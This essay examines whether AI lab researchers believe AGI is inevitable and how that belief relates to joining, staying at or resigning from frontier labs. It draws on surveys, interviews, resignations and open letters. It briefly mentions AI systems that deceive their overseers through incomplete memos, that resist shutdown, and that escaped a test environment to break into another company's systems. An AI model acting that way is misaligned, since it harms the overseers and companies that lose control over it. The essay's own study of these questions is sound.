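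Nick, another of the 18, said "It's not something you can stop" when discussing AI's effect on jobs. He left it to others to decide how society should adapt. Yet he also worried that people who resisted AI would slow down research. Strictly speaking, these views are consistent, since people can delay something they can't prevent, as Teller admitted about the hydrogen bomb. But if opponents can delay AI, opposing it isn't necessarily pointless, even if nobody can stop it.

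Most of the 18 reassured themselves in other ways. By Hagtvedt's count, 13 focused on the present and eight stressed the benefits, with a few doing both. Of the 13, some were absorbed in technical problems and thought the consequences were someone else's responsibility, while others thought AI was still too primitive to do much harm. Sean, for example, dismissed the AI of the time as "very rudimentary multivariable calculus". Someone who believes his work is too primitive to matter doesn't need to add that others would do it anyway. That belief has become much harder to hold since 2019, so researchers who relied on it may have had to find another reassurance.

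Many of the 46 who set limits also thought that harmful uses of AI were coming whatever they did. Twenty-five of the 64 developers restricted which projects they would take on. Thomas, for example, refused to work on a defence project that would count the cars in a city from aerial photographs. Henry turned down work on real-time video processing because he thought it would lead to drones that could recognise people. Either could have said, very likely correctly, that another programmer would do it. They seem to have asked what they themselves would be doing, as Bernard Williams thought George should.

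Other limits were milder, such as testing a system more thoroughly or keeping a person involved in its decisions. These developers kept building AI, and Hagtvedt found that setting limits helped them enjoy it. That is good if the limits made the work safer, but otherwise they may work like an excuse, relieving developers' worry without reducing the danger. Her study doesn't show which is true, because she recorded what people said about their limits and did not check whether they kept to them.

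She may also have found more limits than she would have in a random sample. She reached most people through introductions from earlier interviewees, although she asked for colleagues who might disagree with them. After limits came up in the early interviews, she began asking about them more directly, and a person who has just described a possible disaster might be embarrassed to say he is doing nothing about it. Pseudonyms make this easier to admit, and Mark and Nick were fairly frank, but they also prevent other researchers from asking Mark in 2026 whether he still thinks he isn't unique.

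### Conversations in San Francisco

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, has talked to researchers who are building the most capable AI models. She would spend an hour asking someone from a frontier lab, whether a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, about AI's effects on the world. She described these conversations on an 80,000 Hours podcast that its host, Qureshi, dates to 4 June 2026.

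Sun asked AI researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs. Almost all of them said they had no idea, and most expected AI to destroy a great many jobs within a few years. She said it is not unusual for lab researchers to put the chance that AI kills everyone at around 10 per cent. So she asked why they were building it. The more common answer was probably that the benefits would be worth the risks, because AI would cure diseases and make everybody richer. She also found "a pretty broad sense of techno-determinism", the belief that somebody will build AGI whatever anyone does.

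To explain how this feels, Sun imagined a worried researcher at Anthropic who thinks "If I don't do it, they're going to do it", because OpenAI, xAI and Google would keep competing if Anthropic left the race. The researcher then thinks that by taking part she could at least make the product safer, and that she may as well get a share of the money. The words are Sun's summary of many conversations, not a quotation from any one researcher.

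If the summary is accurate, the researcher's reasoning has a gap. She defends her own choice by describing what would happen if Anthropic left the race, but her resignation wouldn't make Anthropic leave. Her choice should depend on whom Anthropic would hire instead, or how it would manage without her. Rivals are relevant to the company's decision to continue, which she doesn't make. She might still be right that she is replaceable, but OpenAI's existence isn't the reason.

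The same researcher also moves from the replacement argument to the participation argument, apparently without noticing. She first argues that her work makes no difference, then that it makes the product safer. The second claim holds only if her replacement would be less careful. Anthropic attracts many people who worry about safety, so the next candidate might be as careful as she is.

Sun herself doesn't think AI's path is fixed. She points out that few people can build frontier models, so their personal beliefs can decide what gets built. She takes an example from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis. In its early days, DeepMind was running out of money because investors thought its plan was mad. Luke Nosek of the venture capital firm Founders Fund backed it, largely because he believed AGI was possible. In a small way, his belief helped to make itself true,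 but this is only one case, and another backer might have turned up later.

Employees of frontier labs rarely speak freely in public, and a reporter who knows them socially can hear things off the record that they wouldn't write on a survey form. But Sun did not say how many people she had talked to or how many had made each argument, so "probably more common" is an impression. Readers can't tell whether her friends are typical or whether she has summarised them fairly. Private talk can also encourage bravado. When Qureshi suggested that some of it might be posturing, Sun agreed that people exaggerate, but she had heard the same things in enough private conversations to take them seriously.

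### A share of the future

In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Truex discusses a *New York Times* essay by Sun about a fear among people in Silicon Valley. They worry that once AI can do most work, people who live on wages will have no economic power, and only people who own part of the AI industry will be safe. Sun says that the phrase "permanent underclass" is partly an edgy joke and that most people don't believe in it literally. But she has talked to many young workers who chose a job at an AI lab because they feared ending up in that underclass.

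For these workers, believing that AGI is coming is a reason to join a lab. The belief makes the money seem more urgent, because a salary from another employer may soon be worth much less and shares in a lab may be worth much more. Sceptics usually assume that a researcher wants the money first and brings up inevitability afterwards as an excuse, but here the belief is part of why she wants the money. This reasoning holds even if AGI would arrive just as soon without her, because somebody else would get her shares if she didn't join.

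This argument is selfish and, unlike the participation argument, gives her no reason to be careful once she has joined. It may even give her a reason to oppose a slowdown that would reduce the value of her shares. But she cannot benefit from her shares if the product kills her, so she also has a selfish reason for caution if she takes the 10 per cent seriously.

Nobody has measured how many people join AI labs because they believe AGI is inevitable. Sun reports that a friend doing a doctorate in AI at Berkeley saw about half of her cohort decide to finish early and take jobs at AI labs, and that some had chosen their research topics with those jobs in mind. This is one student's estimate of one cohort. The labs' high salaries, computing power and exciting research problems could also have attracted these students even if none of them had thought AGI was inevitable.

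## Does the belief predict who joins, stays and leaves?

Nearly everyone who has given an interviewer a reason for building AI already had the job at the time. Mark, for example, was already working as a developer when he told Hagtvedt that others would do his work if he didn't. To find out whether the belief predicts what people do, researchers would have to ask people about it before they chose, then follow a group whose members made different choices.

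### Asking before the choice

Imagine a study that asks 1,000 doctoral students whether the most capable AI systems would arrive about as soon without their help, and 400 say yes and 600 say no. Three years later, 120 of the 400 believers and 90 of the 600 others work at frontier labs. Believers were twice as likely to join (30 per cent against 15), so the belief predicted the choice. The study should ask about the student's own effect on timing because a student who calls AGI inevitable may mean only that it is possible. It should also record who applied and was turned down, or it will partly measure whom the labs prefer to hire.

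The University College London team and Field each questioned researchers once, when most had already chosen a career, so it is hard to tell from their results whether the belief came before the job or after it. In the imaginary study, 120 of the labs' 210 recruits (57 per cent) were believers when they joined. If the belief had made no difference, and 21 per cent of each group had joined, the recruits would have been 84 believers and 126 others. But if 36 of those others then adopted their colleagues' belief, a survey of the recruits would also find 120 believers out of 210. Something like this happened at Livermore, where weapons scientists learned the moral case for their work after they arrived.

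Expecting fast progress could also lead people both to believe they are replaceable and to join a lab. Suppose half of the students expect AI to transform the world within a few years. Of these, 60 per cent think they are replaceable and 30 per cent join a lab. In the other half, 20 per cent think they are replaceable and 12 per cent join. Within each half, students who think they are replaceable join at the same rate as those who don't. Overall, 25.5 per cent of believers join, compared with 18 per cent of non-believers, although the belief has no effect on who joins. The young workers Jasmine Sun described, who want shares in a lab before AI takes their jobs, may be an example. Asking students early doesn't remove this problem. The study would have to compare students who expect the same rate of progress, and even then some other difference between them might explain the result.

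### What researchers said they would refuse

Surveys about refusing work come closer to measuring a choice. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers in autumn 2019 who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered at least some questions. Asked what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly.

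People are poor judges of what they would do in a crisis, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Defense Department project that used AI to analyse images. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen resigned, or roughly one for every 250 who signed. But Google then decided not to renew the contract, so it is unclear whether the other signatories would have left if it had.

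The replacement argument applies to autonomous weapons at least as well as to AGI, because arms companies in several countries want to build them. So the researchers who said they would resign either rejected the argument in this case or thought they would be hard to replace. Zhang and colleagues' main results don't show which. But 58 per cent of their respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. That would fit the idea that people who object to the act itself care less about whether they are replaceable.

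The survey also asked respondents to rate how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Most problems scored about 2.5, but competition between the United States and China scored only 1.8, while the American public gave it 2.5. If fear of China had drawn many of these respondents into AI, they would probably have rated the competition higher. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that respondents may have thought the danger was real but that careful management wouldn't help, which is close to calling the race inevitable.

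In a 2020 survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Aiken, Kagan and Page asked AI professionals in American industry about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. Most were positive or neutral, and they were more willing if the project had a humanitarian purpose. Someone who relied only on the replacement argument would have no reason to care about the purpose, because they would expect another programmer to do the work either way.

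Both surveys predate ChatGPT and concern military work, which many AI researchers see quite differently from building AGI. The 2024 London survey did cover belief in inevitability, but the published results don't connect that belief to jobs people took or turned down.

A better study would not be very difficult to run. Some of Zhang and colleagues' respondents had also taken part in a 2016 survey, and the team used public information to identify each respondent's type of workplace. The questionnaire also asked for forecasts of AI progress. Adding a question about replaceability and looking up the same people's employers three years later would provide most of what the imaginary study needs.

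### Why Coxon left

Without such a study, the best evidence about leaving comes from people who have explained why they left. In October 2026 *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises the interviews in Chinese. One interviewee, Jacob Coxon, joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later.

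Belief in inevitability doesn't seem to be why Coxon joined the industry. He told the magazine that the job had at first felt much like other mathematical research, and that he had thought he could leave the strategy to other people. He also joined Anthropic even though it had dropped its pledge to pause about three months earlier.

The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* reprints an interview in which Coxon told *TIME* that he left because "things are speeding up" and "they're not under control". He "definitely" regretted his part in it, but said the world had looked very different three years earlier. According to *TIME*, a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year convinced him to leave. Some of those involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation.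 Coxon had assumed that everyone would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close.

His employer's belief in inevitability, rather than his own, probably contributed to his resignation. He later wrote that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race to AI that improves itself and had justified this by "a belief in its inevitability", as Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports. In particular, he disagreed with its leaders about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative. He thought they could. It isn't clear whether he already thought so when he took the job in May, so nobody can say that a change of mind about the race made him leave.

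In his resignation post he was optimistic about coordination, but within ten days he told people online that he had resigned partly out of "a feeling of hopelessness about the future". He may have felt both, since someone can think an agreement is possible and still feel hopeless after hearing how few of his managers expect one.

The decision was somewhat easier for him financially than it would be for most of his colleagues. He gave up his Anthropic shares, but Axios reports that he still has equity in OpenAI. That equity is also a reason to believe him, since the kind of slowdown he wants would probably reduce its value.

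Coxon's description of his colleagues is the most direct testimony that the belief keeps people in their jobs. He discussed his decision with many of them, and they broadly agreed about the danger. But he told *TIME* there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted that the race was happening and focused on making their own work as safe as they could. He thinks this is less true of OpenAI, where he said many more people were there just for the money or hadn't thought much about the stakes. At Anthropic, he wrote in his post, people understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly".

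If Coxon is right, belief in the race matters most where people are most afraid, as Sykes and Matza's theory would predict. But he had known his Anthropic colleagues for four months at most, and he was publicly urging them to stop putting their heads down. They may also have told him about the race because it was easier to discuss than their salaries.

### The same belief, the opposite choice

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the industry seemed stuck in "a really bad equilibrium". He thought that even if one lab wanted to be responsible, others could cut corners to catch up, which would push everyone to go faster. A year later, Anthropic said much the same about its rivals when it explained why it would not promise to pause alone. Adler left OpenAI and Anthropic kept building, even though they held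 similar views of the race.

The replacement argument permits a researcher to stay but gives her no reason to, so whether she should stay depends on her other beliefs.

| | She can make it safer from inside | She can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can stop the race** | Stay and work on safety | Leaving costs the world nothing, so pay, friends and conscience decide |
| **People could stop the race** | Stay, unless she could do more good by campaigning | Leave and campaign, or organise her colleagues first |

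Daniel Kokotajlo seems to have moved along the top row. He worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and had talked to people at Anthropic since its founding. He told *New York Magazine* that he kept hearing the same plan: gather power, become important, and then use that influence to do good. He called this a moral debt. The company does something dangerous today and promises to make up for it later, but it can keep delaying as long as it has competitors. When he pressed for changes at OpenAI, its leaders listened carefully and said they agreed, but did nothing.

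Kokotajlo had lost confidence that being inside would help, but he still expected a race. He went on to found the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. If asked, he might well have said such a race was likely both before and after he resigned.

Jeff Wu's case is harder to judge. He spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on keeping control of AI systems smarter than people, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He told the magazine that OpenAI justified itself by emphasizing the enormous benefits and playing down the most extreme risks. Anthropic, he said, stressed the risks, but this required a story in which its competitors were evil. In that story, OpenAI and China were irresponsible, so Anthropic had to push ahead. Wu evidently came to distrust this story, but he could doubt that Anthropic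 was so much better than its competitors and still believe they would carry on if it stopped.

Others seem to have left for reasons unrelated to the race. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, which wants independent auditors to check AI companies' safety work. He said companies shouldn't judge their own work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research team, was mainly worried about how hard the transition would be for people who lose their jobs. Some of the eight objected to military contracts, and some thought they could do better research elsewhere. A person could give any of these reasons whether or not they thought AGI was inevitable.

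不懂经 concludes that these people knew about the dangers before they joined, and that what changed was their trust in the companies and their leaders. This fits Kokotajlo very well and Wu fairly well. It fits Coxon less well, because he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that competitive pressure would make it do so in future. An employee's trust is also much easier to change than her forecast. She can learn from one bad meeting that her managers won't listen, but she sees hardly anything at work that would help her predict what a rival would do if her company stopped.

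### People who share the fear and stay

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

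According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon decided that the argument about rivals wasn't a good enough reason to keep working, while Hubinger decided it was. That is a plausible guess about Hubinger, but he doesn't say why he stays in any of the posts that Stanciuc quotes.

Hubinger may not need the argument about rivals. He works on making AI safe, whereas Coxon worked on making it more capable, so Hubinger can think both that Anthropic should slow down and that it would be worse off without him. Drake Thomas, who also works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance that humanity survives. He gave up nothing by saying so, but if he meant it, his shares aren't what keeps him there, and he must think that resigning would improve that chance by far less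 than 1 per cent. On the invented figures used earlier, the departure of an irreplaceable researcher would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 13 in a million, which is nearly 800 times smaller. Even that assumes her work was speeding AI up, and losing a good safety researcher might raise the chance of catastrophe instead.

A person's job could therefore explain both what she believes and whether she stays, so a proper study would have to compare people who do similar work. But the job can't be the whole explanation. *TIME* noted that many of the best-known researchers to leave with public warnings had worked on safety, and that Coxon was unusual because he hadn't. Some people responsible for building the models also have doubts, yet stay. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks the global race needs to slow down or stop, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so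 worried* (2026). Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote a few hours before Coxon's resignation that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure.

People also stay for reasons that have little to do with forecasts. One *New York Magazine* interviewee compared leaving a lab to giving up one's nationality. Kokotajlo remembered a researcher telling him that he was nobody now and asking who would protect him. Coxon said that staying can be a way of coping with powerlessness, because an employee at least gets to see the next model being trained. A fatalist who feels this way may stay because the lab is the least frightening place to wait. If so, the belief helps keep her there, but not through the replacement argument.

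### Who speaks in public

People who publicly explain why they left are not representative of everyone who leaves, and even less of everyone who could have left. In February 2026, CNN (2026) described a wave of departures in which the former head of Anthropic's safeguards research warned that "the world is in peril" and an OpenAI researcher warned that the technology could manipulate users. Reporters are more likely to quote people like this than to write about an engineer who changed companies for a shorter commute or a student who decided not to apply. Coxon and Wu had each previously left OpenAI for Anthropic without such a warning, so a list of resignations would count their change of labs as leaving.

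Kokotajlo made a rare attempt to count everyone in a group. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his August 2024 estimate that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained, a loss of nearly half within months. Finding out whether belief in the race affected who left would require knowing what all 30 had believed beforehand, including the 16 who stayed.

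Some who left weren't free to talk. When Kokotajlo resigned, OpenAI would let him keep the shares he had already earned only if he signed a promise not to disparage the company. He refused and eventually kept his shares, but colleagues who signed had good reason to stay silent, whatever they believed.

Belief in inevitability may affect which former employees speak publicly. Suppose 500 employees think the race can be stopped and 500 think it can't, and 50 from each group resign, so the two groups are equally likely to leave. Among those who resign, 20 who think the race can be stopped give interviews, hoping a warning will help, compared with only five from the other group. Newspaper readers would then hear from 25 former employees, 80 per cent of whom thought the race could be stopped, and might easily conclude, wrongly, that people who think it can't be stopped are more likely to stay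 in their jobs.

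## Can the belief be changed?

Someone who builds a technology because she thinks it is inevitable might stop if she decides that it isn't. She might also refuse to build it while still expecting it, as Isidor Rabi did when he signed a statement against the hydrogen bomb while predicting that the government would build it. Arguing with researchers is the obvious way to change the belief. Showing them what their colleagues think, or agreeing on a rule, may change what they do even if they still hold the belief.

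### Arguing with researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked whether AGI would ever arrive, then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive that needs a person to approve its plans based on a one-page memo, and wins approval more often if the memo leaves things out.

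At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said AGI would happen, and 55 accepted each argument. Those who objected to the first argument often said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch them. Some pointed out that people don't reliably do what others intend either. Those who objected to the second mostly said that nobody would design an AI's goals so badly, or that people would be watching it. Another 17 thought misuse was the bigger problem.

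Gates emailed 86 of the researchers that July, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had led them to do something new at work. These shares are high for one conversation with a stranger, but the study had no control group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their views anyway. AI news that year may have influenced some of them. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April, and in June a Google engineer made headlines by claiming that a chatbot was sentient. People may also have wanted to be polite to their interviewer. A better study would interview half the researchers about something else, and ask everyone the same questions about AI before and after.

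Gates also didn't ask which way people's beliefs had moved. Among those who had accepted the first argument, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with 60 per cent of the others, so some of the effect may have been interest rather than agreement. New actions were more common among those who had accepted the argument (9 of 47, against 3 of 35). Nobody who had told Gates they might be interested in research on aligning AI reported doing anything new, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on what people say they might do.

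These conversations were about whether AI is dangerous and hardly touched on whether anyone could stop it. Only three researchers are recorded as mentioning an AI race, though nobody searched the transcripts for it systematically. Persuading someone of the danger could backfire, because on Sykes and Matza's theory a researcher who becomes frightened of AGI and keeps her job needs an excuse more than she did before.

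An argument against the belief itself would have to concern something researchers can check. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein, for example, greatly overestimated the chance that a rival would publish first. An experimenter could show half of them the true figure and see whether that half took more care over their next protein than the other half did. The same experiment with AI researchers might strengthen the belief, because many of them do have close rivals.

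Events may change more minds than arguments. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a man named Nick who used to think slowing AI down was pointless, "like slightly delaying a roller coaster". He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew, and now thinks an extra six months might decide how things go. Nick may be as sure as ever that AGI is coming, but he now sees more value in delaying it, and that can affect a decision about whether to slow down as much as doubting that AGI is coming would.

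### Finding out what colleagues think

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think the others do not. Suppose 70 of a laboratory's 100 engineers would welcome a slowdown, but each guesses that only 20 would. Nobody says so for fear of being the awkward one, and everyone takes the silence as proof that the guess was right. Ziegler and colleagues found something similar in their Amsterdam markets, where traders underestimated how much the others cared about the donations.

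Correcting such a mistake can change what people do. *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, reports an experiment with about 500 young married men in Riyadh. By custom, Saudi husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives worked. The great majority of the men privately thought women should be able to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The economists told a randomly chosen half the true figure. About 32 per cent of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with about 23 per cent of the men who weren't told. Months later, the wives of the men who were told were also more likely to have applied for a job.

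A husband in Riyadh needed to know only that his neighbours wouldn't disapprove, but an engineer who fears a race needs to know what her rivals will do, and that is harder to learn from their opinions.

In two open letters in 2026, AI workers tried to give people that knowledge. In February the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon turned to Google and OpenAI. This made the replacement argument a bargaining tactic, since each company had reason to fear that its refusal would only send the contract to another company.

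Staff at Google and OpenAI replied with a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that officials were trying to split the companies by making each fear that the other would agree first, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). They asked their leaders to stand together and refuse. The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by 10 March (Fortune, 2026).

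The signers were right about how the pressure worked, but they weren't the people the Pentagon was bargaining with. OpenAI made a deal, which Dario Amodei called "safety theater", and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Staff from rival companies then backed Anthropic in a court filing, which Fortune describes as an unusual show of solidarity. By March, engineers at the two companies knew far more about where their counterparts stood, but their leaders could still decide otherwise. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted about 450 signatures. Almost 400 were from Google, a tiny fraction of its well over 150,000 employees. Some of the employees who didn't sign must have disagreed and some must have been nervous, but a list of names can't show how many there were of each.

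### "Pacing the Frontier"

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. In it, employees of the frontier labs asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but would like the option (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

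An open letter asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening, when about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were much more likely to sign than these figures suggest. Those who signed included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

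Some signers hoped to correct pluralistic ignorance. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatures and comments (akrolsmir, 2026), Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination "becomes possible" once people in China, the United States and the various labs see that the others also want to slow down. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

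There is some evidence that people learned from the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo revised his published probabilities for how the world would handle advanced AI in a more hopeful direction, largely because of it. Mowshowitz wrote that support was stronger than he had thought. But both are outsiders, and nobody is known to have asked lab employees before the letter what they thought their colleagues believed. Anthropic employees may have had little to learn, since Jacob Coxon found that his colleagues there broadly agreed about the danger.

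The signers also have only a vague idea of one another's positions. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its lead and avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. Both could sign because the statement asks only for an option. Mowshowitz considers this masterful drafting because it attracted so many important names, while Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. Both have a point, but the broader the wording, the less a signature shows about what the signer would do if a rival stopped, which is what the other players in an assurance game need to know.

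"Pacing the Frontier" was also fairly safe to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 people to sign did so anonymously, which suggests that some thought signing was risky. Signing "We Will Not Be Divided" meant putting pressure on one's employer, so those signatures are better evidence of conviction.

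In September, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Anthropic brought in outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. The White House issued an accord that recommended similar steps across the industry, and it also moved towards setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model.

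It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The break-in had already alarmed the companies, and AI was improving quickly. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* links the chief executives' sudden interest in September to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher a few days earlier. China, whose cooperation Klingner had hoped for, called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

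Critics object that the people who signed went on building. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doesn't think anything about AI's future is inevitable, and wants governments to set the pace instead of the companies. The objection is stronger against executives, who could slow at least one company themselves, than against an ordinary engineer who signed. She asked for a way to slow everyone down, and she can keep working until there is one without contradicting herself.

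The signers included both Coxon, who resigned within two months, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed.

### Agreeing on a rule

Researchers can follow a shared rule without believing that a technology can be stopped for good. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Some worried that they might accidentally put a cancer-causing gene into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Several of the signers were planning or already doing this kind of work.

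The moratorium had no legal force, but nobody is known to have broken it. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that grew stricter with the risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed that a few of the most dangerous experiments should not be done. The National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

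Hardly anyone at Asilomar thought that biologists would or should give up recombinant DNA. They expected the technology to be developed, yet they still stopped work for seven months. The bird-flu researchers who paused in 2012 were in much the same position. Researchers sacrifice less by pausing than by refusing for good, because nobody loses the work to a rival as long as everyone waits.

In December 2024, 38 scientists went further and argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror cell unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. Many of life's molecules come in one of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror cell would be made from the opposite forms. Chemists can make some of these, and a few biologists had hoped eventually to build a whole cell from them. Immune systems recognise microbes partly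 by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either.

Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal. This is better evidence for the power of argument than Gates's follow-up, because she changed her own research at some sacrifice. But the argument that persuaded her was about the danger, and she did not first have to stop believing that somebody else would make the cell anyway. The few people who might have made one were largely the people she was talking to, and a mirror bacterium that escaped would threaten its makers as much as anyone else.

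Several things made these rules easier to agree on than a rule for AI would be.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A modest number of laboratories | Nobody yet, and only a few groups were heading that way | A few companies with thousands of staff |
| Rewards for going ahead | Mostly scientific, with the first drug eight years away | At least ten years away | Very large and immediate |
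| Known military rivalry | None | None | The United States and China |
| What people agreed to give up | Some experiments for seven months | Whole cells, but not mirror molecules | Nothing binding |

The rewards seem to matter a great deal. In 1977, several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene, and the first biotechnology companies had appeared. That year, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the government had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Researchers had no comparable reward within reach during the moratorium three years earlier.

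The lack of a military rival was partly an illusion. In the early 1970s the Soviet government secretly began a large programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons. If Berg and his colleagues had known about it, they might have found it harder to persuade American officials, and perhaps themselves, to wait. They would still have been right to try to prevent an accident in California.

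AI meets one of the conditions, because fewer companies can train a frontier model today than there were laboratories able to do recombinant DNA work in 1974. But Berg could decide what happened in his own laboratory and persuade the others by telephone, whereas an AI company also has shareholders, customers and a government that wants to stay ahead of China. Mirror life is still a useful precedent in one respect, because scientists objected before anyone had built a career or a company on finishing the cell. It is too late to do the same for AGI, because people have already built careers and companies on developing it.

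A rule could still influence researchers who are convinced that others would build the technology without them, if a clear norm makes that belief a weaker excuse for taking part. Bartling and Özdemir's experiments suggest that it might.

### Slowing down without changing one's mind

Amodei has changed what his company does while keeping much of his old belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must improve AI more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise.

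Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January or later, to deal with safety and security concerns. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but they evidently didn't think a short delay would ruin the company.

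The change is real but small, and it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if waiting put it at a serious disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to copy the racing as well as the example. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

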